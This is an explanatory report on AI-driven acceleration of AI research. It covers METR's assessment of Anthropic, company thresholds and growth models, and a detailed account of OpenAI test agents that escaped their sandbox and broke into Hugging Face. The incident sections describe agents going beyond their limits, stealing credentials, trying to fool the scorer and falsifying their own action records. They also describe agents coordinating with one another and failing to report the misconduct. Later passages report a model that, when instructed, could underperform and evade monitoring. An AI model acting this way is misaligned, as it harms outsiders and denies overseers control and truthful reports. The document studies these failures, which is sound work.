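*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that both limits would slow progress but not necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms have already made experiments and training runs more efficient, so further improvements could reduce both limits. In the example above, halving the training time would allow a cycle of six weeks. Companies can also buy more computers, but then the pace depends partly on money and chip factories.

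### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, covers work that METR staff did at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training and computing data, headcount, staff surveys and records of how much code people and AI agents produced. They also held about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic provided free access to its models.

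Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data, and METR worked from records without trying the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company had therefore made about as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two. The Indian Express reports that the assessment included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. The public models alone fit a different explanation, in which scores jumped once with the release of Claude Mythos and then rose at the old pace. Zvi Mowshowitz argues on his blog, thezvi, that the unreleased models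 rule out this explanation.

METR also used other evidence to reach its overall judgement. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which have exact instructions and results that somebody can grade.

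### How firm is the factor of two?

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks varies, the estimates ranged from 1.1, which would be a negligible acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

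The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny. METR suggests two explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Another weakness of the index as a measure of A in the growth model is that nobody knows whether a gain of five points always represents the same proportional gain in ability. If it does, a steeper line on the index means a higher growth rate. Otherwise, the line could steepen because of how the index is scaled. The benchmarks also measure ability less well as models approach the maximum score.

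Good results on well-specified tasks don't always carry over to ordinary work. A March 2026 study, summarised in METR's *Notes*, found that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed a benchmark's tests. METR therefore lists the index's focus on checkable tasks among the reasons its estimate may be too high. METR also gives reasons the estimate may be too low, including signs that some growth rates have risen again recently and that the index has at times understated the growth in models' real effects.

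The pattern is more convincing than any one figure. The acceleration surprised METR, which had expected a large speed-up to require a remarkable increase in something else because of diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power. Its staff changed their minds after seeing the internal data, but outsiders cannot check most of what persuaded them.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

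METR confidently ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute as an explanation for the acceleration. It thought other causes unrelated to AI assistance had probably played a large part in late 2025. It believed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, though this was a guess with substantial uncertainty.

Saying that AI development is twice as fast as before is different from saying that it is twice as fast as it would be without AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. With the same 80 per cent share, AI would have made progress about 1.2 times as fast if the pace had risen only to 1.3, and about 2.1 times as fast if it had risen to 3.

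The interviews suggest how AI might produce such a gain. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, staff said that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

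Even if the twelvefold figure is accurate, it is consistent with overall progress only doubling. A researcher who prepares an experiment in an hour instead of a day and a half still has to wait for a computer to run it, and most ideas fail no matter how quickly someone tests them. Respondents may also be comparing their current work with how they would work if they suddenly lost their AI tools, after a year of organising their work around them.

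People still direct the work rather than leaving AI to build its own successor. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. METR judged that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described early signs that it might soon.

METR found no convincing sign that algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would hold back further progress over the next 12 months. It therefore saw a significant risk that progress would accelerate further. But its view of individual bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, so it was not confident that it had found them all. A year is also a short period for testing whether ideas get harder to find.

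### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement let Anthropic redact anything not already public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether a conclusion depended on it. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR saw but could not describe.

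Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This concern is reasonable if one believes that speed is dangerous, but the redactions leave the public relying heavily on METR's judgement.

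The arrangement might bias the result in either direction. A company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was, has a reason to look fast, while one with a safety threshold for acceleration has a reason to look slow. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. It disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety.

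### The companies' figures and thresholds

Before METR's assessment, most of the evidence came from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were each merging eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. It adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

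Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, estimates how much research output would rise if researchers produced eight times as much code. For instance, if output grew with the cube root of the amount of code, it would double. Kwa concludes from several standard economic models that coding agents alone more than double what a researcher at Anthropic can produce, provided each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful. Others at METR, where he works, disagree. Even if he is right about individual researchers, Anthropic also needs computing power to turn their work into better models.

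In September 2026, Anthropic published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the result depends on how those models apply the term "leads". A share of the work also doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, development would be only 1.35 times as fast. The remaining work could still limit the overall pace, particularly if AI takes over the easy work first.

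Extrapolations from such figures vary widely. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extends Anthropic's trend and finds near-complete automation of the company's research plausible by the end of 2027. Kwa's simple model from February 2026, which METR lists among its notes, predicts 99 per cent automation in about 2032.

Anthropic also has a formal threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which it sets at twice the pace. In May 2026, METR reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion that it was below such limits. A staff survey in the report had too few respondents and questions that were too coarse, among other faults. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for details of a survey behind the claim of a fourfold gain, such as the wording of the question and how long people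 spent answering it. It also asks Anthropic to say so if the company doesn't consider the survey very meaningful.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2, but with less confidence than before because its best tests no longer detected improvements (Benzinga, 2026). METR also read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, that version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

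METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read the later assessment, thought that Anthropic had also crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Whether it had depends on the baseline. The August report compared the pace with what it would have been without AI, and by the arithmetic above, a doubling of which AI accounts for 80 per cent falls somewhat short of the threshold. METR also found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI alone causing a doubling, so Anthropic was at least close. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its thresholds.

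OpenAI uses named levels instead of a multiple. On 17 November 2026, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, High means that a model helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. To reach the next level, Critical, a model must either be a better AI research scientist than any human or produce a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A High rating describes how much a model helps researchers, and it can't be compared directly with METR's 1.9 because the same assistance could speed up a company a lot or a little, depending on what else limits its progress. OpenAI also aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

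### Catching up with rivals

Anthropic's progress may have sped up because the company adopted methods that a rival already had. nostalgebraist argues this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, using the ordinary Epoch index. The pace of progress among the best models roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models. Nearly all of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's pace did not increase until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled.

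According to nostalgebraist, each company has sped up only once. If AI assistance had doubled the pace of a field that had already doubled once, the best models would now be improving at four times the original rate, and on this account they are not. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were still poor in 2024. The simplest explanation of Anthropic's acceleration might therefore be that it began large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems a year after OpenAI did.

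Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* gives this explanation some support. Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined. For those three, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A change of method produces this kind of bend, whereas AI speeding up its own development should produce a curve that keeps getting steeper.

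METR's results also partly fit this account. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth before late 2025 may have been unusually low and that causes other than AI mattered most at the beginning. Catching up could also explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when all developers are included. But METR had detailed data on Anthropic's reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI. A method borrowed in 2025 could have started the faster pace, and AI assistance could have helped sustain it in 2026.

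Comparing companies would help settle the question. OpenAI has had its reasoning methods since 2024 and also uses capable agents, so its progress should speed up a second time if AI assistance is the main cause. If OpenAI stays on its current trend and Anthropic's progress slows to match it, catching up will look like the better explanation.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noticed a similar problem with revenue. Anthropic's sales grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in early 2026, but some of that growth may have come from taking market share from OpenAI, which cannot continue once Anthropic has most of the market. He also considered a one-off increase in computing power as a possible cause, but METR's finding about training compute makes that less likely to explain the rise in METR's scores.

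### Loops too weak to sustain themselves

Even if AI is responsible for most of the doubling, the feedback could be too weak to keep progress accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026) introduces a paper, written with seven other economists, that uses a series of simple models to examine whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

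In the growth model at the start of this section, a weak loop can double the pace of progress. Let λ be 1 and β be 2, and suppose a company increases its staff and computers by 10 per cent a year. Without help from AI, capability growth would settle at 5 per cent a year. If AI multiplies the company's effort in proportion to its capability, growth settles at 10 per cent. AI accounts for the whole increase, but there is still no explosion. If the company stopped adding staff and computers, growth would gradually fade.

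METR's figure of 1.9 is therefore compatible with both a loop that amplifies human effort and the early part of an explosion. A rising pace wouldn't show which one is happening, because the first kind of loop also speeds up for a while before it levels off. Researchers could learn more by estimating how fast progress would continue if a company held its staff and computing constant. No company is likely to try this, but data on algorithmic progress from teams of steady size might substitute. Anthropic removed METR's estimates of algorithmic progress from the public report.

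In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, the philosopher who also questioned the step from instrumental convergence to catastrophe, disputes the broader claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that its defenders have offered little beyond assumptions about growth. He also points out that good ideas tend to get harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow a whole process, and hardware eventually meets physical limits.

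One of his examples is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to the 2010s, but only because companies increased their research effort about eighteenfold. That increase is small compared with the growth in transistors, which multiplied about two million times over around 21 doublings. With λ at 1, these figures imply a β of only about 0.2. If AI capability behaved like transistor counts and AI did all the research, the loop would explode.

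Thorstad can reply that more transistors do not bring a proportional gain in intelligence. In chess, performance has improved roughly linearly while computing power grew exponentially, so β would be much higher if A were measured by chess ratings instead of transistors. The value of β depends on how A is measured, and nobody has a measure of intelligence that settles which version is right. Thorstad's argument shows that a loop does not necessarily lead to an explosion, and METR's data don't overturn it. But the data make it harder to maintain that diminishing returns have already cancelled whatever AI contributes.

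A slower loop could also be dangerous. Thorstad's conclusion at most rules out a rapid rise to vast superiority, and an agent with a bad objective can do serious harm with far less capability than that.

### Whose self, and towards what?

Eryk Salvaggio has asked what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. At Anthropic, it is fairly clearly the company, including its staff, computers and models. Claude helps to build a later Claude, but people choose the research programme, pay for the training run and decide whether the result is good enough. Calling this self-improvement by an AI credits the model with decisions it doesn't make, and can also make a company's choice to go faster look like something that happens to it.

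Salvaggio also doubts that progress on checkable problems gives AI the judgement to abandon a failed line of research. METR's results don't settle that doubt, since they are strongest for tasks with gradable answers and staff still supply most of the direction. If the share that Claude leads, 26 per cent, keeps rising and the supervision becomes a formality, the "self" in "self-improvement" would increasingly mean the model rather than the company. This could happen without an announcement or a sudden jump in speed.

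The speed of improvement is not evidence about an AI's objectives, because a model that cared about people and one that gave them no weight could earn the same benchmark scores and write the same training code. A twofold acceleration supports the weaker form of the premise, in which AI helps to improve AI under human direction. It does not show what the resulting systems will pursue, and it reduces the time people have to find out.

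Evidence about objectives has to come from models' behaviour, both in tests and in events like the break-ins of 2026. The tests are becoming less reliable. In November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents investigate 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability, in work listed by METR. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because the surroundings looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

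## Incidents in which agents harmed outsiders while pursuing a task

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so an unstaged accident can be better evidence of how it will behave. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, several hundred of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research who spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

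### An impossible task

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent has to use to obtain a piece of data called the flag. The instructions prohibited any other method and stated that an agent using one would fail. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

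Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks the specified flaw cannot be used to get the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent). These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

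OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all fetched software from the same internal server. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found traces of other agents there. It asked them for ideas by creating a folder and writing its message as the folder's name. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through the server.

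The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, which would have earned them full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scoring program would check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore spent days trying to get around this check, although according to METR, OpenAI didn't run one. Some tried to replace the target program with one they could exploit, while others tried to falsify the record of their actions or interfere with the scoring.

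As part of this work, agents broke into Hugging Face to look for records of earlier attempts at the tasks, which could have shown how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems to reach private data. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours. They gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

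Many of the agents' runs ended abruptly early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. By then the agents had no general way to fool the scorer. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July.

### Why the agents joined

METR used AI to read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and to label their apparent motives. The AI could assign several motives to the same agent.

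| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 seemed to be trying mainly to find solutions or records. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's report instead describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

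The two motives are hard to separate, since a record of an earlier attempt could contain both a solution and a clue about the scoring. METR also didn't have time to check the labels carefully. METR's account still seems better supported, because the agents could already calculate the flags and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. On either account, the agents sought Hugging Face's data to get a better score.

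Agents often had only a vague idea of how the attack would help. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers had reasoned that old records might contain something new and that it had plenty of budget left to help the others.

### Indifference, error, story or hostility

Indifferent pursuit of a goal explains more of this record than incoherent error, the continuation of a story, or hostility. Indifferent agents would be expected to do harm when it helps them and seldom otherwise. Agents with solvable tasks rarely needed the board, and few of their tasks came up there. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part when their tasks were harder and when they had more time to reason. One leading coordinator pursued the attack on Hugging Face in case its network connected to the computers running the coordinator's target program. After other agents found no connection,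 the coordinator seemed to drop the attack, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

The agents also gathered internet access, login credentials and administrator rights, which would help with many tasks. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, and OpenAI's training had probably encouraged it. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website offered no way to set one. The agent took full control of the machine and changed the time, and the training rewarded it. Another agent, which had to recreate a hidden software library, broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. It was also rewarded. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computers became more common during the training that contributed to the research model.

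These agents also helped one another, even when doing so couldn't improve their own scores. Some set up alarms to send details to the board when the scorer read their flag, though their own runs would be over by then. One announced an experiment that might crash its computer and never reported back. Another gave up a large remaining budget, reasoning that its own chances were already close to nothing and that the others would learn something. METR noticed no agents that took the group's help without contributing to the shared work. OpenAI had trained the models to collaborate, which may explain this. The agents seem to have given considerable weight to one another's success but very little to the interests of outsiders.

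The agents did give some weight to outsiders' interests. One recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent, but another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access. Such concerns rarely made much difference. This seems similar to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result that an agent with a little concern for a region may still take its resources if it gains enough elsewhere.

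Confusion also played a large part, since the whole project rested on a false belief about the scoring. There is less evidence that the agents misunderstood what they were permitted to do. They may have treated messages from other agents as instructions, and some regarded the board as an authority that could approve their plans. But in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found that agents often acknowledged that they were doing something unintended. It found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent decided to continue after writing: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

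The attack also doesn't look like the erratic failure that Hägele and colleagues found on long tasks, because hundreds of agents worked in the same direction. But agreement among these 700 participants is much weaker evidence than 700 independent observations would be, because most were copies of one model and they were reading the same messages.

Some of the agents' language resembled science fiction. They wrote about the "collective", and one had to accept "permadeath" before an experiment. If they were continuing a story, plainer wording should have changed what they did. METR couldn't test this on the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. OpenAI did find in preliminary experiments that the tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when agents had the instructions and software used in its commercial products. But those instructions encourage models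 to stay within bounds, so the drop could just as well come from clearer priorities, as in Google DeepMind's shutdown experiments. Continuing a story also wouldn't explain why agents with impossible tasks were so prominent.

METR doesn't list resentment as a motive. The AI that labelled the transcripts chose its own labels, so frequent talk of revenge would probably have shown up, although a search designed to find it would be stronger evidence. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His opinion carries some weight because he works for the victim. Agents did express frustration, but in METR's clearest example it was with another agent that had apparently overwritten shared work.

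### How far to trust the agents' reasoning

Much of the evidence about motives comes from the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. There are good reasons to take it seriously here. The agents wrote openly about cheating. They also worked hard to falsify their recorded actions but seemed uninterested in changing their recorded reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to look at it. If so, they had less reason to pretend in it. Their actions also mostly fit what they wrote, since they searched for records of earlier attempts and information about the scorer.

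The record of those actions is less secure. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, in which an agent had faked the result of a command. All were small, obvious tests, but METR acknowledges that subtler ones would be harder to spot. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two organisations are describing different records.

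METR also had to rely on an AI system to read most of the evidence, because there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary didn't make the deception clear. METR noticed no deliberate lies in Sol's analysis but couldn't rule them out.

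Agents frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but METR's scans found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. A lenient reader could have missed some signs, which matters most for these findings on concealment. The scans also found only three to six agents that considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none of them did. One noted that there was no user to notify, while another thought reporting the exposed credentials wasn't its task.

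The companies' interests may have affected the accounts too. OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine, allowed it to publish only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and could remove anything not already public. METR accepted no payment, but it used OpenAI's models for free in the analysis. It says it stands by its conclusions but was aware while drafting that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

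### How unusual the break-in was

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, but its own chronology makes the event look less exceptional. Agents had begun leaving one another notes on the shared server in May, when a training task needed a file they couldn't reach. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using the server in the same way during an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it. The agents' heavy use of the server brought it down on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, and the new message board appeared the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Staff missed chances to interrupt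 the agents without any agent having to resist being switched off.

However, only a small proportion of the agents were involved. OpenAI launched tens of thousands in these experiments. If that means at least 20,000, no more than about 6 per cent used the main board. People have studied this case closely because it went badly, so it is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave. It also involved models with reduced safeguards, working on tasks that required them to attack software. An agent answering customers' complaints would have less reason to think of hacking when it got stuck.

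The break-in shows how a bad habit can carry over from one stage of development to the next, but it is not evidence about recursive self-improvement, because none of these agents changed its own weights or built a successor. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents could already use a message board and reach the internet through the shared server. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code left over from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access to the server. In both cases, people ran the training and the agents used what earlier agents had left behind.

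Other developers have also had incidents, possibly with different motives. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. An agent in such a test may be able to reach real computers while believing they are part of the exercise. If that happened, Anthropic's agents could have harmed outsiders while thinking they had permission, which few of OpenAI's agents seem to have thought. The damage could be just as bad, but configuring the test correctly would prevent it. An agent that knowingly crosses its limits needs different training or barriers it cannot get past.

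The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, so at least 103 runs had none. This is a better indication of frequency than a single famous break-in because it includes the uneventful runs. But the count doesn't show whether the agents were indifferent or confused, since either can lead to an unsanctioned action. METR cites the institute's account when it notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

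### Whether newer models stay within bounds

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped using the research model, isolated its tests more strictly and monitored them more closely. It also changed how it trains its models to respect limits. GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September, was the first major test of those changes. OpenAI says Astra had no part in the incident.

OpenAI built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. The company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a broader simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. These large improvements support the optimists' view that developers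 can train a model to respect limits even when ignoring them would help it finish its task.

The perfect score should be treated with some caution, because OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about. Even 1,000 clean runs would not rule out a failure rate of 0.3 per cent. At that rate, 60 out of 20,000 agents would fail, and a single agent's request for help was enough to start the main message board in July. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the system card to say that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in every setting. It also told readers to consider the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

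Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than Sol's. According to the system card, Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in the reasoning, and it stresses that these results come mostly from tests with such instructions. But if a model like Astra broke into another company, investigators might learn less about its motives from its written reasoning than METR learned about those of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.
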